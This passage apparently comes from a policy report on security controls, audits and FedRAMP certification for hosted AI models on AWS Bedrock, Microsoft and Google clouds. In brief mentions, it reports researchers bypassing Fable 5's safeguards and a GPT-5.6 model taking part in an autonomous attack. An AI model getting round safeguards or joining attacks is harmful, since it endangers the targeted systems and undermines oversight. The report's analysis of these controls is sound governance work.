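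In the re:Post thread *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a customer who wanted an alert for sudden spikes in use found that calls to bedrock-mantle appeared on the bill but not in the logs or usage metrics. AWS confirmed that the endpoint didn't support invocation logging and suggested billing alerts, audit events or logging inside the application. Billing data can arrive many hours late, so billing alerts were a poor substitute for live ones. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) announced the missing metrics on 1 June. AWS's *Monitor the bedrock-mantle endpoint* lists only those metrics and CloudTrail as monitoring tools.

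In August 2026, AWS began recommending bedrock-runtime for new applications. A few days later, it rewrote the sample code for 49 models from companies other than Anthropic to call bedrock-runtime by default. Until then, developers who copied those samples got the endpoint that had no invocation log and had audit events for model calls turned off. AWS didn't give security as a reason for the change, but beginners who copy the new samples now get the better-monitored endpoint.

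### The case for releasing quickly

If AWS had delayed Fable 5 until the retention setting had a console page, customers could have bought the model from Microsoft, which offered it the same day as AWS, or directly from Anthropic. An impatient team at the insurer might have opened its own Anthropic account, outside the company's IAM policies and logs. A release with a few gaps on a platform the security team already supervises can be safer than an unsupervised purchase elsewhere.

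Competition also pushes providers to release models quickly. Amazon lists 16 Claude models for Bedrock, from Sonnet 4 in May 2025 to Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, or about one a month. A provider that released each one three months late would always be selling models that its rivals had already replaced. Farris criticized the Fable launch as an effort not to look left behind. But this pressure also benefits customers, since newer models can do their work better.

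Security teams also want new models early. AWS offered Mythos 5 to selected customers for finding software vulnerabilities and screening work on biological threats. If attackers can get similar abilities from other models, a delay mainly hurts defenders. A limited preview is a sensible compromise for such a model because vetted teams can start work while the provider learns how people misuse it.

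Providers of hosted services can also fix some mistakes quickly for every customer at once, which makes early release less risky. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. According to Classmethod, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and it was in place when the model returned on 1 July. Customers didn't have to install anything. By contrast, each customer had to update Google's Vertex AI software kit to fix the bucket flaw, and some probably still haven't.

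But this argument applies only to faults on the provider's side. AWS could replace its metadata service centrally, but it couldn't recover credentials already stolen or narrow every policy customers had copied from its examples. Customers who shared text with Anthropic in June couldn't use the September change to take it back. Central control can also interrupt customers' work, as it did when Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks.

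A customer can also adopt new models more slowly than its provider releases them. Scott Dawson, who runs the payment company DECTA UK, told Willing that AI-driven fraud is forcing financial firms to respond faster, but that they still need to test changes to their fraud and compliance systems before deploying them. The insurer can follow this advice by blocking new models by default and allowing each one after a review, so that it depends less on the provider having every control ready on release day.

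### Why the dates can't prove haste

A control may arrive later than its feature for several reasons. The provider may have rushed, or it may have learned what customers needed only after they began using the feature. Engineers may also need a stable feature before they can build a control around it. For Fable 5, a third company set the condition that caused the trouble. Only internal plans and messages could show whether managers knowingly released a feature without its control.

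The launches in the table are also a biased sample, because they include cases that drew complaints or left visible gaps. Researchers would have nothing to write about if a feature arrived with all its controls. AWS did release ready-made policies alongside both its API keys and bedrock-mantle. Measuring how often controls lag would require listing every feature a provider released in a period, deciding in advance which controls each one needed, and recording when they arrived. It would also require doing the same for non-AI services, such as databases, because cloud companies may always have added some controls late.

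The release dates are imperfect. AWS's history page lists Claude Opus 4 as entering legacy status on 1 October 2024, more than seven months before the launch date on the same page. It also lists the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, four days apart. An announcement doesn't always mean that customers can use a feature. AWS said in its launch post that Fable 5 worked on both Bedrock endpoints, but on 1 July Classmethod could not find it on bedrock-mantle in any of the five regions it tried. The model appeared there by 5 July. Gaps of several months are still meaningful despite errors of this size, but a gap of a few days may not be.

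## Audits, official reviews and rules

Auditors can see internal records that customers and security researchers can't. They can ask who approved a change to a server, or check whether former employees still have accounts. But an audit covers only the systems in its scope, and its report often describes a period that ended months earlier.

### What the audits examine

SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report assesses whether the controls are well designed on one date. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months, so it is stronger evidence. New services often start with Type I because they have no history to test. The separate European cloud that AWS opened in January 2026 received a Type I report first, according to heise's *AWS European Sovereign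 Cloud receives first compliance certifications*.

AWS's *SOC* names Ernst & Young as the auditor. Each SOC 2 report covers 12 months ending in March or September, and AWS issues it about nine or ten weeks later. Bajwa, Jain and Murphy write in *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* that the edition for the period ending 31 March 2026 covers 188 services. Claude Fable 5 and its data retention setting became available on Bedrock on 9 June, so the earliest report that could cover them is the one for the period ending in September, which AWS normally issues in late November.

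Auditors work from samples. Suppose AWS requires a second engineer to approve every change to the machines that run Bedrock. The auditor might pick 25 changes from the year and ask to see the approval for each. If 5% of all changes had gone through without approval, the chance that all 25 in the sample were approved would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. A clean result makes widespread neglect unlikely, but an auditor can easily miss an occasional lapse.

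AWS also writes the controls. The auditor checks that the controls meet the criteria and that staff follow them, not that customers have every control they might want. Bedrock-mantle launched in December 2025, during the period covered by the spring report, but its missing invocation log wouldn't count against AWS unless AWS had made such a log one of its controls. Customers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the full report. AWS publishes a shorter version, called SOC 3.

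ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security risks, and ISO 42001 is one for managing the risks of developing and using AI. Certification bodies check whether a company has a working process for finding and treating these risks. An ISO 42001 auditor might ask whether a provider assessed the possible harms of a new AI service before launching it, but wouldn't normally try to break into the service.

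FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks cloud services for US government agencies. The four schemes compare as follows:

| Audit | Who checks | What they check | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | Samples of evidence that the company's own controls worked | 12 months at AWS, with two overlapping reports a year |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body | How the company manages security risks, from documents, interviews and sampled records | Three-year certificate, with a smaller check each year |
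| ISO 42001 | A certification body | How the company manages AI risks, from similar evidence | Three-year certificate, with a smaller check each year |
| FedRAMP | An independent assessor and FedRAMP's own staff | Security controls from a US government standard or, on a newer route, measured results | Yearly assessment and quarterly reports |

A tick beside Bedrock on AWS's list of in-scope services can cover features that no auditor has examined. Once a service is on the list, AWS counts its generally available features as in scope unless it has excluded them, and auditors review them "at the next opportunity for assessment". AWS adds new services to the list based on expected use and demand.

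Exclusions can be easy to miss. AWS's list for a Canadian government programme includes Bedrock but leaves out Bedrock Marketplace models that need a subscription. An agency that saw only the name "Amazon Bedrock" might assume that every model available there had passed.

### Bedrock's FedRAMP certification

FedRAMP certifies a service for particular regions and at a particular level. Bedrock's history shows how long each part can take:

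| Date | Event | Days since Bedrock's general release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2023 | Bedrock becomes generally available | 0 |
| 1 August 2024 | Bedrock gets FedRAMP High, then the strictest level, in one region | 308 |
| 23 May 2025 | AWS announces High approval for four Claude and Llama models, and for Agents, Guardrails and other features | 603 |
| 25 June 2026 | AWS announces High approval for OpenAI and NVIDIA models | 1,001 |

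AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024) concerns the GovCloud (US-West) region, part of a separate group of AWS regions for government work. An agency using Bedrock in an ordinary region couldn't rely on that authorization, and neither could a European insurer using Bedrock in Frankfurt.

Guardrails, the content filter, had been generally available for 13 months before its High approval appeared in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). Until then, an agency limited to approved features would have had the certified service without its main safety filter. The wait was longer than for most of the controls in the release records, but it covers only the approval of a finished feature, not the time AWS took to build it.

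AWS's public descriptions can also be out of date. *Amazon Bedrock Security and Privacy* still mentions only the certification in GovCloud (US-West). The list that AWS updated on 11 November 2026 shows Bedrock and AgentCore certified at Class D (formerly High) in GovCloud and at Class C (formerly Moderate) in AWS's ordinary US regions.

Each model also has its own status. In May 2026, the newest Claude models listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* were Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, although AWS had been adding about one Claude model a month. An agency has to check the model, region and level before use.

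According to a footnote in AWS's November list, certification of Bedrock's serverless models covers encryption, access controls, monitoring, secure transmission and the environment where the models run. The footnote doesn't mention how a model behaves, so a certified model could still be open to prompt injection.

Each agency must also authorise its own system, including the settings it has chosen. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says many people mistook a FedRAMP authorisation for a "blanket risk acceptance" across the government. FedRAMP now calls it a certification, partly to end that confusion.

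### The faster route

Under the older FedRAMP process, a provider wrote hundreds or thousands of pages about its controls, hired an assessor and found an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, drops the sponsor requirement and replaces most of the writing with evidence for what FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counts 63 of them in 12 themes. For example, a provider might supply data showing how many staff accounts require a second factor instead of describing its login policy.

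Automated evidence can reveal a control that fails between yearly assessments. But the provider supplies the measurements, and an indicator can detect only the problems it was designed to measure. Agencies also need people who can interpret the evidence. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reported in May that most agencies hadn't yet reviewed a 20x package.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) gave some AI services priority on this route. To qualify, a service had to:

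- offer business features such as single sign-on;
- keep customers' data separate;
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers;
- be available through the government's main purchasing programme;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

Priority went to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, so it suited chat products better than a model API that developers build on. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list.

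By November 2026, ChatGPT held a pilot FedRAMP 20x certification at Class C, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. Perplexity held the first full one, which MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* says required more assurance than the pilot. Anthropic was still seeking certification. No service had reached Class D under 20x, so 20x doesn't yet replace the older process for the most sensitive systems. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the older process on 11 June 2027.

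Reviews have also become faster under the older rules. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said the average time for a final review fell from a year to under 30 days (*FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort*, Federal News Network, 2026). At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of FedRAMP's more than 80 staff worked on assessments, and the program then moved almost everyone else to that work. The staffing change explains how it cleared its backlog without necessarily checking less. But Waterman was describing his own program, and review times don't show how many problems reviewers found.

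### New models after certification

For hosted models, FedRAMP's rules on changes may matter more than the first review. Providers used to give agencies 30 days' notice and get approval before a significant change, as National Law Review explained. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could send notices instead of asking permission. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes by their effect:

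| Type of change | Example | When the provider must tell agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | An ordinary software patch | Not required |
| Adaptive | A new model on an approved AI service, if no new service receives federal data | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that sends federal data to an outside company | 30 and 10 business days before the change, and again afterwards |

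On a certified service, Claude Fable 5's original requirement to share prompts with Anthropic would probably count as transformative under the new rules. AWS would then have had to notify agencies in late April, before Anthropic announced the model on 9 June. The version that AWS staff review would be easier to treat as adaptive, so agencies might hear about it only after their employees had started using it.

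FedRAMP argued that prior approval was a "devastating bottleneck" that delayed security improvements along with new features and encouraged providers to run separate government versions of their services. This is a good reason to let providers patch quickly, but a weaker one for letting them announce new models only after releasing them, since a new model can behave differently even if it runs on the same machines. For a transformative change, FedRAMP recommends an outside review where human judgement is necessary, but doesn't require one.

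In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already certified. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that this came weeks after one of the models took part in an autonomous attack. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Waterman had said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some companies had objected that they lacked the resources to fix such flaws within days.

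Agencies have to request access to AWS's change notices, and the insurer can't use that process because it is a private company. But on 10 November 2026 FedRAMP began showing the date each service in a certified product became available. If it keeps those dates accurate, researchers could compare them with launch dates across many providers, without relying on the launches that drew complaints.

### The review of Microsoft's security

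A government review can cover broader questions than an audit. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read US officials' email. The State Department discovered the theft in logs that Microsoft charged extra for at the time. In a 2024 report, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

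The break-in involved hosted email, so the report isn't evidence of a flaw in Foundry, but it does concern the same company and the identity systems on which Microsoft's cloud services depend. The board also examined how managers set priorities, which a SOC 2 report would not do. The US government dissolved the board in early 2025, leaving no equivalent body to judge whether Microsoft had changed.

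Microsoft's own programme, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), began in November 2023. Microsoft says in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The work includes stronger separation between tenants and safer defaults. Microsoft chose the objectives and graded the results, so the counts are better evidence of where it is working than of how much safer customers are.

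Dudley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in April 2026 alone. In a recorded meeting in May, a manager described "a mad dash" to catch up. At least one team, then, couldn't fix serious flaws as fast as a model could find them, but many of the bugs may have been in the code for years, so they don't show that Microsoft's recent work is careless. Unlike Foundry, SharePoint is also software that many customers run themselves.

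### Cloud flaws without a public record

If Microsoft or AWS fixes a flaw on its own machines, customers may never hear about it. Software makers normally give a flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The system developed around software that customers install themselves, and they need the number to find the right patch. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes a 2019 rule that allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws only if someone outside the provider had to act.

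Practice changed in 2024, though only for the worst flaws:

- In June, Microsoft (2024) announced numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install. It acknowledged that providers had previously kept quiet about such fixes.
- In November, Google Cloud adopted a similar policy, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. It labels these flaws "exclusively-hosted-service" so that customers know they don't need to act.
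- AWS's handling of two recent flaws was uneven. It assigned a number to the AgentCore harness flaw, which it fixed for everyone, but told customers nothing about the one in Amazon Quick.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 policy brief, argues that public records of security flaws are distorted because the company with the flaw also judges its severity, as AWS did with Amazon Quick. A flaw without an identification number also can't appear in the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026. The brief notes that there is no process for checking whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in another, even though cloud services often share software.

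Publishing everything could bury the notices that require action among those that don't, and the US database that adds details to CVE entries was already falling behind after submissions rose 32% in 2024. But customers may need to act even when they have nothing to patch. If a flaw had exposed the insurer's claim letters, the insurer would want to search its logs and might have to tell policyholders. Help Net Security's *Why cloud vulnerabilities need CVEs* uses the stolen Microsoft key as an example. The theft wasn't a software flaw, but Microsoft's faulty check of the key arguably deserved a CVE number.

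Notices are most useful when they report whether a flaw has been exploited. In one 2026 entry, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a flaw in how virtual machines handle memory, lists the protections Google had put in place, and reports no evidence of attacks on customers. The insurer couldn't find out for itself whether customers had been attacked.

### Governments and release dates

The US government has also begun to affect when customers can use a model. Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which kept Fable 5 off Bedrock for 19 days in June 2026. AWS's certifications and contracts could not have prevented this. An insurer that had moved its claims tool to Fable 5 would have needed another model that its policies already allowed, ideally from a different developer.

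A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An extra month could help a cloud company prepare its controls, but only if the developer also shares its plans with that company.

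The main requirements of three state AI laws apply to large companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. AWS doesn't take on these duties by reselling Claude, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have them for models they train themselves. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Those audits will examine how Anthropic manages the risks of Claude, while AWS's auditors and customers will still have to check the logging and access settings on Bedrock.
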